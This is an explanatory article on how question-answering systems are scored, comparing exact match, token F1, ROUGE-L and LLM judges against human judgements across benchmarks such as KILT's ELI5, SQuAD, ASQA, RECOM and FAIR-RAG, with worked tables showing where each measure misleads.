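Some of the system's lead on the leaderboard may come from the length of its answers. Krishna and colleagues didn't have the other systems' answers, but examples from a public demo, in which the language model BART answers from retrieved passages, averaged 59 words. When they cut their own system's answers to about 56 tokens, ROUGE-L fell by 2.2 points. Their system led the leaderboard's BART entry, which doesn't use retrieval, by 2.6 points on the test questions. If that entry's answers were as short as the demo's, length could explain most of the lead.

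### The passages made no difference

Krishna and colleagues also replaced the seven retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. The volunteers also saw little difference: 40% preferred the answers based on retrieved passages, 33% preferred those based on random passages, and 27% chose neither.

The ROUGE-L scores correctly reflected that the two sets of answers were about equally good. But the leading system on a benchmark for finding and using knowledge was apparently ignoring the passages it found, and its score didn't show this.

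KILT has a combined score meant to connect the answer with its source. It counts ROUGE-L as 0 unless the system's top passage comes from a Wikipedia page that annotators marked as useful. The score doesn't check whether the answer used that page, so a system with a good retriever could score well even if its answer generator ignored the passages. The page labels are also uncertain. Petroni and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement on ELI5 at 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

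### ROUGE-L scores above F1

Several of the published results on the test questions have a ROUGE-L above token F1, which is impossible if both scores use the same cleaning and counting:

| Entry | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, a language model without retrieval | 16.1 | 19.1 |
| BART | 19.2 | 20.6 |
| The question, copied five times | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system, p = 0.6 | 22.9 | 23.2 |

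The two columns must therefore come from different processing. Normally, only word order can separate F1 from ROUGE-L, but here some of the disagreement in the rankings above may come from the software. The human answer might still rank below the system on ROUGE-L if both scores used the same rules, but we can't tell from the published averages.

The Python package rouge, which computed ROUGE-L incorrectly for every summary in Grusky's tests, shows one way this can happen. In its GitHub documentation, the package scores a 44-word text against a 73-word reference. Recall is 28/73, or 0.384, for ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and 19/49, or 0.388, for ROUGE-L. The package divides by all 73 reference words for ROUGE-1 but only by the 49 distinct ones for ROUGE-L, so ROUGE-L recall is higher even though fewer words match.

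This rule would not penalize repetition. Five copies of a ten-word question with no repeated words contain 50 words but only ten distinct ones, so ROUGE-L precision would be the same as for a single copy, while F1 would count all 50 words.

That resembles the result for the copied question, but it doesn't prove that this rule produced the KILT scores. Removing articles only for F1 could also make ROUGE-L higher than F1, and the tables don't show which differences affected the scores.

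The ROUGE-L score also depends on the version of the package. PyPI's *Full Python ROUGE Score Implementation (not a wrapper)*, which documents version 0.3.1, gives a ROUGE-L of 0.287 for the same two texts, compared with 0.447 in the GitHub documentation. In the older example, precision is 19/43 and recall is 19/74, so ROUGE-L still counted repeated words. The older F-score also fits a β of precision divided by recall, the unusual choice in Leite and Soares's tutorial, while the newer one fits a β of 1. The latest release, pltrdy's *rouge 1.0.1*, came out in July 2021, a few months after Krishna and colleagues reported their scores.

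### After 2021

Krishna and colleagues concluded that ROUGE-L against reference answers was not a meaningful way to evaluate long answers. They recommended that researchers test their systems with random passages, remove paraphrased questions from the test data, and develop measures of factual correctness.

The leaderboard kept F1 and ROUGE-L as its measures. *Open Domain Question Answering On Kilt Eli5*, a copy of the leaderboard, lists another entry above theirs, with an F1 of 27.1 and a ROUGE-L of 24.5. It lists no paper that explains the gain. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Library for Knowledge Intensive Language Tasks*, KILT's code last changed in March 2022 and is now archived. Researchers have continued to use the benchmark, and *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* reported ROUGE-L on ELI5 in 2025.

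### RECOM: newer models and shorter answers

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of Reddit question. It used 15,000 questions from r/AskReddit, where people mostly ask for opinions and experiences (for example, "What is the least stressful job?"). All the questions date from September 2025, after the models' training, so the models couldn't have memorised the replies. Removing the questions that any model declined to answer left 11,528.

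Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered in under 50 words. The references were the direct replies to each question, with a median of 14 per question, and the best match counted. For comparison, Krishnappa and colleagues shuffled each model's answers so that every question received an answer to a different question:

| Model | Average words | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
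| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 23.7 | 21.1 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 25.1 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 23.3 | 18.1 |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 23.4 | 17.4 |
| Shuffled answers (average) | 23.9 | 15.2 | 12.3 |

For every model, real answers scored higher on ROUGE-L (16.7 to 21.8) than shuffled ones (11.7 to 12.8). Shuffling doesn't change the length or style of a model's answers, so the difference must come from how well their words fit the question.

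The models were harder to tell apart. The largest difference, between Falcon and Granite, was 5.1 points, but scores varied so much from question to question that this was only 0.40 standard deviations. Part of this difference may also come from answer length. Answers averaged 19 words, and the two models with the shortest answers had the highest ROUGE-L.

ROUGE-1, which is close to token F1, is higher than ROUGE-L for every model, as expected. The gap grows steadily with answer length, from 2.6 points for Qwen to 6.0 for Llama, probably because a longer answer has more matching words that can be out of order. These two models have almost the same ROUGE-1 score, but their ROUGE-L scores differ by 3.7 points.

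The ranking also depends on how the program combines the references. Qwen's ROUGE-L is higher than Granite's when the program uses the best match (21.1 to 16.7), but lower when it averages over all replies (5.6 to 6.2). A short answer, such as Qwen's "I was on Facebook", can match one short reply very well and still share almost nothing with the others.

The models may be similar in quality. Three LLM judges also found little difference between the models in how well their answers reflected the replies, although the judges easily recognised the shuffled answers. Without models of clearly different quality, the experiment can't show whether ROUGE-L would detect a real difference.

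### Why the two studies found different things

On ELI5, random answers scored about as well as a published system, while in RECOM they scored well below every model. The two studies used different kinds of random answers. Krishna and colleagues compared a system's answers with human answers to other questions, so length and style could differ along with the topic. Krishnappa and colleagues compared each model's answers with random answers from the same model, which removed those differences.

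RECOM's texts were also much shorter. Two unrelated 20-word answers share fewer common words than two unrelated paragraphs, which may be why RECOM's shuffled answers scored around 12 and the random ELI5 answers around 16. The exact figures aren't comparable, because RECOM used stemming and had a different number of references.

RECOM included nothing like the copied question. Its shuffled answers were easy to detect with ROUGE-L because a shuffled answer is usually off topic. The copied question exposed the measure's weakness on ELI5, where it scored 3.8 points above a random answer by using the right words without answering anything.

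## How well the scores agree with human judges

Researchers test a measure by asking people to judge a set of answers, then checking how closely the scores match those judgements. Exact match, token F1 and ROUGE-L agree fairly well with people when the answers are short phrases copied from a text. They agree much less when models answer in sentences, and the agreement can disappear on open questions with long answers.

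### How researchers measure agreement

Suppose people rate four answers from 1 to 5, and a program computes the token F1 of each:

| Answer | Human rating | Token F1 | Rank by rating | Rank by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

A rank correlation compares the two orders and ignores the size of the differences. It is 1 if the orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Two versions are common:

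- Spearman's correlation uses the differences between the ranks. With n answers and no ties, it is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), here 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.80.
- Kendall's correlation counts pairs of answers. People and F1 agree on which answer is better in five of the six pairs and disagree on B and C, so it is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

Spearman's and Kendall's correlations can give different values on the same data, so a Spearman figure from one paper isn't comparable with a Kendall figure from another. Some papers use Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks.

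In other studies, people see two answers and choose the better one. A measure's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher, and random guessing gets about 50%.

If people mark answers only as right or wrong, researchers need a cut-off, such as 0.5, to turn F1 and ROUGE-L scores into the same labels. Accuracy can then mislead, because a program that accepts every answer is 90% accurate when 90% of the answers are right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

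Human judges also disagree, so expecting a score to match them perfectly isn't realistic. Many studies therefore report how well the judges agreed with each other.

### Early tests on short answers

Chen and colleagues' 2019 study, the source of the "two men" and "tip A" examples, used 1,300 model answers from three benchmarks. Two of the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely its information matched that in the reference answer. The researchers left out exact matches, since any measure can score those correctly.

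| Benchmark | Answers | Measure | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (books and films) | 500 | ROUGE-L | 0.71 |
| SemEval (everyday situations) | 300 | ROUGE-L | 0.57 |
| ROPES (causes and effects) | 500 | Token F1 | 0.59 |

The two raters' scores correlated at 0.94 or higher on every benchmark, so the measures had plenty of room for improvement. ROUGE-L did worse on SemEval, where answers are worded more freely. For example, the reference answer to a question about why some people threw away old batteries is "They were no longer useful". METEOR, which also matches synonyms and word stems, did better than ROUGE-L on NarrativeQA (0.75) and SemEval (0.64).

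ROPES is difficult for F1 because its questions usually offer two similar answers, such as "test A" and "test B". A wrong answer then shares words with the right one. The raters gave about 400 of the 500 ROPES answers the lowest rating.

*Tomayto, Tomahto*, a 2022 study by Bulian, Buck and colleagues at Google, collected 23,260 human ratings of model answers that didn't match the reference answer to a SQuAD question. Raters saw the question, its passage and both answers, and decided whether the model answer could replace the reference without losing important information or adding anything misleading. They accepted 55% of the answers that exact match rejects.

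The next table shows why F1 can't separate the good answers from the bad ones. The scores use SQuAD's cleaning:

| Question | Reference answer | Model answer | Acceptable? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency? | HIV/AIDS | HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication | Yes | 0.29 |
| Besides sunny days, what is typical of Southern California's weather? | infrequent rain | rain | No | 0.67 |
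| What types of teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | Yes | 0.80 |
| How are NP and co-NP, two classes of computing problem, related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | No | 0.83 |

No F1 cut-off classifies all four answers correctly. The answer about teachers is acceptable only because the question already contains the word "teachers", and F1 is calculated without the question. Bulian and colleagues also warn against treating F1 as a measure of how correct an answer is, as if an answer with 0.6 were twice as correct as one with 0.3. In their data, every range of F1 above 0 included a sizeable share of acceptable answers.

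On the test set, F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 matched the raters' judgments on 76.0% of answers. With a cut-off chosen using the training data, it matched them on 82.9%. Two raters who saw the same answer agreed 92% of the time.

### Scoring single answers and ranking systems

A measure can misjudge many single answers and still put systems in the right order. Bulian and colleagues also computed benchmark scores for three systems on SQuAD. The last column is the share of answers that were correct according to people:

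| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

Both measures underestimate every system but rank them in the same order as human judges do. The gaps they show between systems are less reliable. Luke leads XLNet by 1.2 points on exact match but by only 0.1 points according to human judges, which is within the margin of error. Much of Luke's apparent lead therefore came from using the expected wording more often.

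Exact match also exaggerates the gap between BiDAF, the oldest of the three, and Luke (18 points instead of 13.5). All three systems copied their answers from a passage, so the answers were similar in form. When one system answers in a word and another in a sentence, exact match can even rank them in the wrong order.

### Learned measures

Human ratings can also be used to train new measures. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) collected 40,000 human scores on answers from six datasets and trained LERC on them. Bulian and colleagues trained BEM on their own ratings. BEM uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether people would accept the model's answer, given the question and the reference answer.

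BEM agreed with the raters on 89.7% of the test answers, close to the 92% agreement between people. LERC reached 80.7%, slightly less than F1 with its best cut-off, so training a metric on human scores doesn't guarantee that it will beat F1 on new data. BEM had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of ratings as those in the test.

BEM did almost as well on another benchmark, Natural Questions, where it agreed with the researchers' own judgments on 87% of 300 answers. However, all its training answers came from passages. In a small experiment with answers that language models had written freely, BEM generally accepted added details, such as a middle name or a more precise date, which the language models might have made up.

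Li and colleagues compared several kinds of measure on answers from a wider range of datasets. Exact match and F1 agreed well with human judges on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where answers are short facts, but not on harder datasets with answers in phrases or sentences. Across the datasets, agreement with the judges ranged from about 25% to 90% for exact match, F1 and BERTScore (which compares words by meaning). Readers therefore need to know the type of question to interpret an agreement figure for any of these measures.

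### Short references, wordy answers

The overlap measures agree with human judges far less in newer tests, where chatbots write the answers. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) put 600 questions from five datasets to five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Three people judged whether each of the 3,000 answers matched the reference answer, and the majority decided. For F1 and ROUGE-L, the cut-off for a match was 0.5.

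| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Token F1 | 28.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 56.2% |
| BEM | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% |
| Entailment model | 83.6% |
| Entailment model plus containment match | 84.5% |

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, in this case whether the answer being scored implies the reference answer. It suits wordy answers because they can imply the reference without sharing any words with it. For example, if the question is whether two people have the same nationality, "Both are American filmmakers" implies "yes".

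The 28.5% agreement is worse than tossing a coin would give because F1 rejected so many correct answers. Together with two other statistics that Balamurali and Cheng report, it implies that F1 accepted only about 42 of the 3,000 answers. All of these were correct, but so were more than 2,000 of the answers it rejected. This happened because of the length limit described earlier. A lower cut-off would have helped, as it did for Bulian and colleagues.

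About 73% of the answers were correct, so accepting all of them would have beaten both F1 and the Llama judge. Balamurali and Cheng blame the Llama judge's result on an output format that allowed only a 1 or a 0, with no reasoning first, but GPT-4o did well under the same restriction.

Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SMILE*, tested measures on nine datasets of questions about texts, images and videos. Four of the researchers rated 25 answers from each. SMILE is their own measure, and it combines a check for the reference answer's key words with an estimate of how similar the two answers are in meaning. These are the Pearson correlations with the human ratings. The last column is the mean for the three text datasets:

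| Measure | All nine datasets | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Containment match | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| SMILE | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Exact match had a correlation of only 0.12 with human judgments, based on three datasets. On the other six, exact match gave every answer the same score, so the correlation is undefined.

Containment match did better than GPT-4o on the text questions, which suggests that the full references usually appeared in the correct answers and seldom in the wrong ones. But with only 25 answers per dataset, a few verdicts can change the result a lot. On one text dataset, GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments was 0.29 when it was given the original references and 0.94 after a small language model had rewritten them as sentences. On a set of about 10,000 answers, GPT-4o and SMILE both had a correlation of 0.82 with human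 judgments.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) tested eight question-answering models on benchmarks like SQuAD. Exact match and F1 correlated less closely with human verdicts than any of three LLM judges did, including the weakest, Mistral 7B.

### Expert opinions on long answers

Judges of long answers need to know the subject, so Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, from biology to law, for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Some pairs had two answers written by people, and others had one by a person and one by GPT-3. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and explained their 260 judgements in writing.

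The researchers then checked how often 12 automatic measures chose the same answer as the experts:

| Method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% |
| ROUGE | 58% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 68% |
| GPT-3 model trained on human preferences | 69% |
| Another expert | 80% |

ROUGE agreed with the experts less often than always choosing the longer answer would, although ROUGE's figure excludes history questions, which had no reference answer. When explaining their choices, the experts mentioned factual accuracy most often, and they also valued completeness. A longer answer has more room to be complete, but it doesn't necessarily share more words with the reference.

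Scoring a model by its similarity to a human reference could also penalize it for writing a better answer than the reference. When experts compared GPT-3's answer with a popular human one, they preferred GPT-3's 62% of the time. The rate ranged from 90% in economics and law to 24% in history.

Xu and colleagues also applied the measures to judgements from earlier studies. In the preference test that Krishna and colleagues ran on ELI5, ROUGE scored the preferred answer higher in only 43% of the comparisons between a human's answer and a model's. Always choosing the human's answer would have been right 81% of the time.

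### Closed and open questions

How well ROUGE-L works on long answers depends heavily on the question. Xian and colleagues had people rate 2,079 answers from seven models for correctness and informativeness. The answers came from three benchmarks:

- WikiEval has factual questions based on recent Wikipedia pages.
- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, whose long answers should cover several short facts.
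- ANTIQUE has open questions from Yahoo! Answers, many of which ask for reasons, instructions or personal experience.

The table gives the overall Spearman correlations, multiplied by 100. The judge is a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, with either brief or detailed instructions:

| Benchmark | ROUGE-L | Judge, brief instructions | Judge, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval | 55.8 | 51.4 | 49.0 |
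| ASQA | 11.4 | 42.0 | 55.0 |
| ANTIQUE | −7.9 | 83.0 | 85.2 |

ROUGE-L does well on WikiEval because a closed factual question has a limited set of correct facts. A good answer about a space mission, for example, has to name the same spacecraft, agency and date as the reference, so the two share those words. ROUGE-L's slight lead over the judge doesn't mean much, since WikiEval contributed only 50 questions. With Kendall's correlation, the judge with brief instructions is slightly ahead, at 43.9 to ROUGE-L's 43.4.

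An open question has no limited set of acceptable answers. If someone asks how to stop a dog barking at night and the reference recommends more exercise, an answer that recommends moving the dog's bed may be just as helpful, but most of the words it shares with the reference will be common ones. On ANTIQUE, ROUGE-L's correlation with human judgments is close to zero, so a higher score is little indication of a better answer.

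Checking for specific facts also worked well on ASQA. Xian and colleagues used a version of exact match that checks whether the long answer contains the required short answers. Its correlation with human judgments was 41.4, almost the same as GPT-4o's with brief instructions and far above ROUGE-L's. Questions like those in ANTIQUE rarely have a list of required facts to check.

Correlations with the ratings differ widely between models, which the overall figures don't show. On ASQA, ROUGE-L's correlation was 53.3 for Mistral-7B's answers but slightly negative for those of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B.

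### Close comparisons

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 7,323 pairs of long answers to 1,618 questions in English and Chinese. It pairs answers of similar quality, such as Reddit answers with similar numbers of votes. Experts checked that each reference covered the points needed to answer the question. Annotators with relevant training then chose the better answer in each pair or declared a tie.

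| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length alone | 47.7% |
| ROUGE-1 | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| People with doctorates | 79.9% |

The ROUGE score here is ROUGE-1, not ROUGE-L. GPT-4o scored only five points higher than ROUGE-1, and even GPT-5 scored 17 points lower than the human experts.

Ties explain part of the shortfall in agreement. GPT-4o nearly always picked a winner, so it recognised only 9% of the English ties and 15% of the Chinese ones. ROUGE-1 produces a tie only if two scores are equal to three decimal places, which is rare for long texts. The model judges also missed key points and failed to penalise false or irrelevant details.

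LFQA-E shows how hard it is to choose between similar answers, but most benchmarks also compare models that differ a lot, which is easier. The same judges did better on Xu and colleagues' expert data, where GPT-4o reached 70.0% and GPT-5 68.9%. These scores are only slightly above the 68% that Xu and colleagues got by always choosing the longer answer.

### Newer judges

GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest judge in LFQA-E's results. Several 2026 studies compare newer LLM judges with people, though on different tasks.

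LLM judges agree well with people when they have a reference answer and only need to decide whether a model's answer is correct. In *AMA-Bench*, people checked 300 of GPT-5.2's answers, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed with them on 92.7%. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, reports 93.1% agreement (kappa 0.86) on 450 answers, which people checked without knowing the judge's verdicts. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 27 of 54 LLM judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. GPT-4.5's kappa was 0.81, compared with an average of 0.80 between two people.

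Judging long texts without a reference is harder for people too. In *InsightPro*, a November 2026 study of AI-generated research ideas, three experts and several LLM judges scored 72 ideas. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with each other, and GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. Weaker judges agreed less with the experts, down to a correlation of 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B.

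*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found a similar pattern when GPT-5.5 judged research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The test had only ten pairs of reports, so GPT-5.5's true rate of agreement with experts could be from about 54% to 80%.

The experts in these studies often disagreed, so a judge can match them and still be unreliable. The studies also don't include answers to ordinary how and why questions. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that earlier tests of judges mainly used short outputs, and that the judges' reliability on long ones remains largely unexplored.

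### Different kinds of error

Overlap measures tend to reject correct answers, while LLM judges more often err by accepting wrong ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, F1 rejected almost every correct answer in Balamurali and Cheng's data. In LongDS-Bench, people rejected 22 of the 225 answers that the LLM judge had accepted, but accepted only 9 of the 225 that it had rejected.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found the same leniency in evaluations of long research reports. Experts and an LLM judge assessed whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of their disagreements, the LLM judge rated the claim as fully supported and the expert did not.

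ROUGE-L falls as answers get longer, but Xian and colleagues found that LLM judges become less likely to give low scores. The human ratings didn't show this pattern. Xian and colleagues deny in their introduction that the judges have a length bias, but they describe one in their results and conclusion. A model that writes longer answers can therefore score lower on ROUGE-L and higher with an LLM judge without its answers becoming more or less useful.

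LLM judges can also favour their own answers. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 judged answers from all three models, each gave its own answers a higher win rate than the other two judges did. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so Xian and colleagues recommend relying more on rankings than on scores, and using several evaluation methods. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists other biases found in earlier research, including a preference for well-formatted answers and for answers that express no uncertainty.

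An LLM judge's scores can also change with its settings. Xian and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. On ASQA, where the ten models' scores were far apart, the ranking didn't change. On WikiEval, where the scores were close, GPT-4o's answers ranked fourth at temperature 0, sixth at 0.3 and second at 0.7. ROUGE-L gives the same score every time if the software and settings stay the same.

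## Why benchmarks report several measures together

No single measure suits every kind of answer, so most benchmarks report more than one. SQuAD uses two scores to show what kind of mistakes a system makes. KILT includes different kinds of tasks and needs a different score for each. ASQA uses several scores to check different qualities of the same long answer.

### SQuAD: two scores for one short answer

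SQuAD reports exact match and token F1 for the same answers, and the gap between the two scores gives an idea of how many errors are only about where an answer begins or ends. Among answers that weren't exact matches, the average F1 was about 0.43 for humans and 0.18 for an early statistical model, because the humans more often found the right part of the passage and selected a few words too many or too few.

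This works because each SQuAD answer comes from a single passage, so an answer that shares words with the reference usually overlaps with it in that passage. When a model writes freely, the shared words may belong to a wrong answer such as "tip A". Researchers still report both scores for such models. For example, *AutoSearch* (2026), which introduces a method for training models to search, reports them on every benchmark.

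### KILT: different scores for different tasks

KILT's eleven datasets cover five tasks, and Petroni and colleagues mostly kept the measure that researchers already used for each dataset:

| Task | Output | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims, linking names to Wikipedia pages, filling in facts | A label or name | Accuracy |
| Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA | A short answer | Exact match |
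| ELI5 | A paragraph | ROUGE-L |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | A reply in a conversation | Token F1 |

Scores from different rows aren't comparable. An exact match score of 20 means that one answer in five matched, while a system can get a ROUGE-L score of about 20 on ELI5 by copying the question as its answer.

"Accuracy" here means exact match without any cleaning. The effect shows up in Zero Shot RE, a dataset that asks for single facts, such as where a person studied. Petroni and colleagues also give F1 scores for it:

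| System | Accuracy | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 44.74 | 49.95 |
| BART + DPR | 30.43 | 34.47 |
| BERT + DPR | 6.93 | 37.28 |

On Zero Shot RE, BERT + DPR, which copies its answers from retrieved passages, has the lowest accuracy of the five systems tested but the second-highest F1. On Natural Questions, where exact match includes SQuAD's cleaning, its exact match and F1 scores are only 8.5 points apart. Many of its Zero Shot RE answers therefore probably differ from the references only in details such as capitalization.

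KILT's combined score for ELI5, which depends on the source page as well as the answer, has counterparts for the other tasks. Each question comes with one or more sets of Wikipedia pages that support an answer. If a set has R pages, R-precision is the share of them that appear among the system's top R pages. R is usually 1, but HotpotQA questions need two pages, so finding only one gives 0.5. KILT-EM and KILT-RL count an answer's exact match or ROUGE-L only if R-precision is 1. These are RAG's results:

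| Benchmark | Usual score | Score if the right pages are required |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (exact match) | 44.39 | 32.69 |
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 71.27 | 38.13 |
| HotpotQA (exact match) | 26.97 | 3.21 |
| ELI5 (ROUGE-L) | 14.05 | 1.69 |

The two columns together show how much finding the right page matters. On Natural Questions, RAG found the right page for 59.49% of the questions. Its exact match was about 55 on those questions (32.69 / 0.5949) and about 29 on the rest. On ELI5, RAG found the right page for only 11% of the questions. Its average ROUGE-L was about 15.4 on those and 13.9 on the others, but this small difference is based on only 66 questions with the right page.

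The stricter scores can be unfair because they give 0 to an answer based on an unlisted page, even if that page has good evidence. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that other Wikipedia pages may also contain the answer.

### ASQA: several scores for one long answer

Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, collected paragraph-length answers to 6,316 ambiguous questions. One asks who ruled France in 1830. Charles X lost the throne in the July Revolution that year and Louis Philippe succeeded him, so a good answer names both and explains the change. Each question comes with two to six more precise sub-questions, which have short answers of their own. The benchmark uses three basic scores:

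- STR-EM is the share of the short answers that appear in the long answer. It applies containment match to each one.
- Disambig-F1 uses a reading model trained on SQuAD 2.0, which tries to answer each sub-question from the long answer alone. The score is the average token F1 between its replies and the short answers.
- ROUGE-L compares the long answer with two human answers and keeps the better score.

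Suppose the sub-questions ask who ruled before the July Revolution and who ruled after it, and the long answer is "France had two rulers in 1830, Charles X and Louis Philippe." STR-EM is 1 because both names appear in the answer. But the answer doesn't make clear who ruled first. If the reading model outputs "Charles X" for both sub-questions, Disambig-F1 is 0.5.

ROUGE-L is better justified on ASQA than on ELI5 because human answers to the same question are more alike in ASQA. Two such answers had an average ROUGE-L of 49.6 in ASQA and 16.9 in ELI5. ASQA's writers followed common guidelines, but they also worked from the same list of short answers, which may have increased the overlap.

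The overall score, DR, is the geometric mean of Disambig-F1 and ROUGE-L:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

A geometric mean falls when its two inputs move apart, even if their ordinary average stays the same:

| Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | Ordinary average | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 55 | 30 | 16.6 |
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

A system therefore can't get a high DR by doing well on one score and neglecting the other. The next table shows how this worked in practice. The last column is the share of points each kind of answer won when people compared pairs of answers to 45 questions and chose the better one overall:

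| Answer | Words | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question, copied eight times | 71.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 15.3 | 1.5 | not rated |
| T5 without retrieval | 62.5 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 33.5 | 15.7 | 21.1 |
| T5 with one retrieved passage | 63.0 | 33.6 | 21.2 | 40.3 | 29.2 | 41.1 |
| The retrieved passage itself | 196.8 | 45.0 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 37.8 |
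| Human reference answer | 64.8 | 98.4 | 77.4 | 49.4 | 61.8 | 88.9 |

ROUGE-L alone would rank T5 without retrieval above the retrieved passage, although T5's answers contained few of the required facts and people liked them much less. STR-EM and Disambig-F1 would rank the passage above the much shorter answers T5 wrote from it, although people rated the two about equally. DR matches the human ratings in both cases, and it also gives the copied question a score near zero.

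Stelmakh and colleagues caution that STR-EM and Disambig-F1 measure only recall. If an answer adds a third, invented ruler of France, STR-EM stays the same, and Disambig-F1 falls only if the addition makes the reading model's answers worse. ROUGE-L penalizes the extra words, whether or not the added claim is true.

### FAIR-RAG: word overlap next to an LLM judge

Recent papers often add an LLM judge to the older scores. Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FAIR-RAG*, did so because exact match and F1 penalize correct answers that use other words or add context. They tested systems that search before answering, with 1,000 questions from each benchmark. IRCoT alternates between written reasoning and searching, and FAIR-RAG is their own system:

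| Benchmark | System | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Standard RAG | 57.0 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 79.5 |
| TriviaQA | IRCoT | 1.6 | 16.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 |
| TriviaQA | FAIR-RAG | 64.5 | 73.1 | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Standard RAG | 8.6 | 18.0 | 28.2 | 36.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | IRCoT | 0.1 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 48.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | FAIR-RAG | 20.6 | 32.0 | 35.0 | 45.2 |

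On TriviaQA, IRCoT and standard RAG have equal containment and judge scores, but their F1 scores differ by 50 points. This is probably because IRCoT's output includes its reasoning as well as the answer.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several linked facts, which system scores higher depends on the measure. FAIR-RAG leads IRCoT by 23.5 points on F1 but trails it by 3.6 points on the judge's score, even though this version of FAIR-RAG uses larger models for some steps. The paper's claim that FAIR-RAG consistently gets the highest judge scores is therefore false on this benchmark. Readers can see this only because the paper prints all four columns.

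The judge's scores need checking too. The judge was Llama-3-8B, which also generated the answers for most of the systems. It agreed with a human expert on 90% of 300 answers, but its error rate can still be higher for one system than for the others. For ReAct, another system in the comparison, the judge accepted 50.3% of the HotpotQA answers, although only 9.6% contained the reference answer. Some answers without the reference wording may still be correct, but a gap this large is a good reason to read a sample.

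### How to read the scores together

| Pattern | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low exact match, high F1 | Extra or missing words, no cleaning, or wrong answers that share words with the reference | A sample of the answers that didn't match |
| High F1, clearly lower ROUGE-L | The same words in a different order, or different software settings | Whether the order changes the meaning, and how the program splits sentences |
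| ROUGE-L above F1 | Different cleaning or counting for the two scores | The code for both scores |
| Low F1, high containment or recall | Long answers, lists of guesses or denials | Answer length, then a sample of answers |
| Low overlap, high judge score | Correct answers that are long or reworded, or a lenient judge | Answer length, and human verdicts on answers that the judge accepted |
| High overlap, low judge score | A wrong name or number, a missing "not", or a judge's mistake | The words that differ from the reference |

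Readers can use the table to decide where to look, but they can't identify the cause from the scores alone. For instance, low overlap with a high judge score can result from a model that paraphrases well or a judge that accepts answers it should reject.

### Blind spots that several measures share

Adding a measure helps only if it can detect an error that the others miss. Token F1 and ROUGE-L both miss a single false word in a long explanation. If the reference answer is out of date, an LLM judge that relies on it may make the same mistake as the overlap measures.

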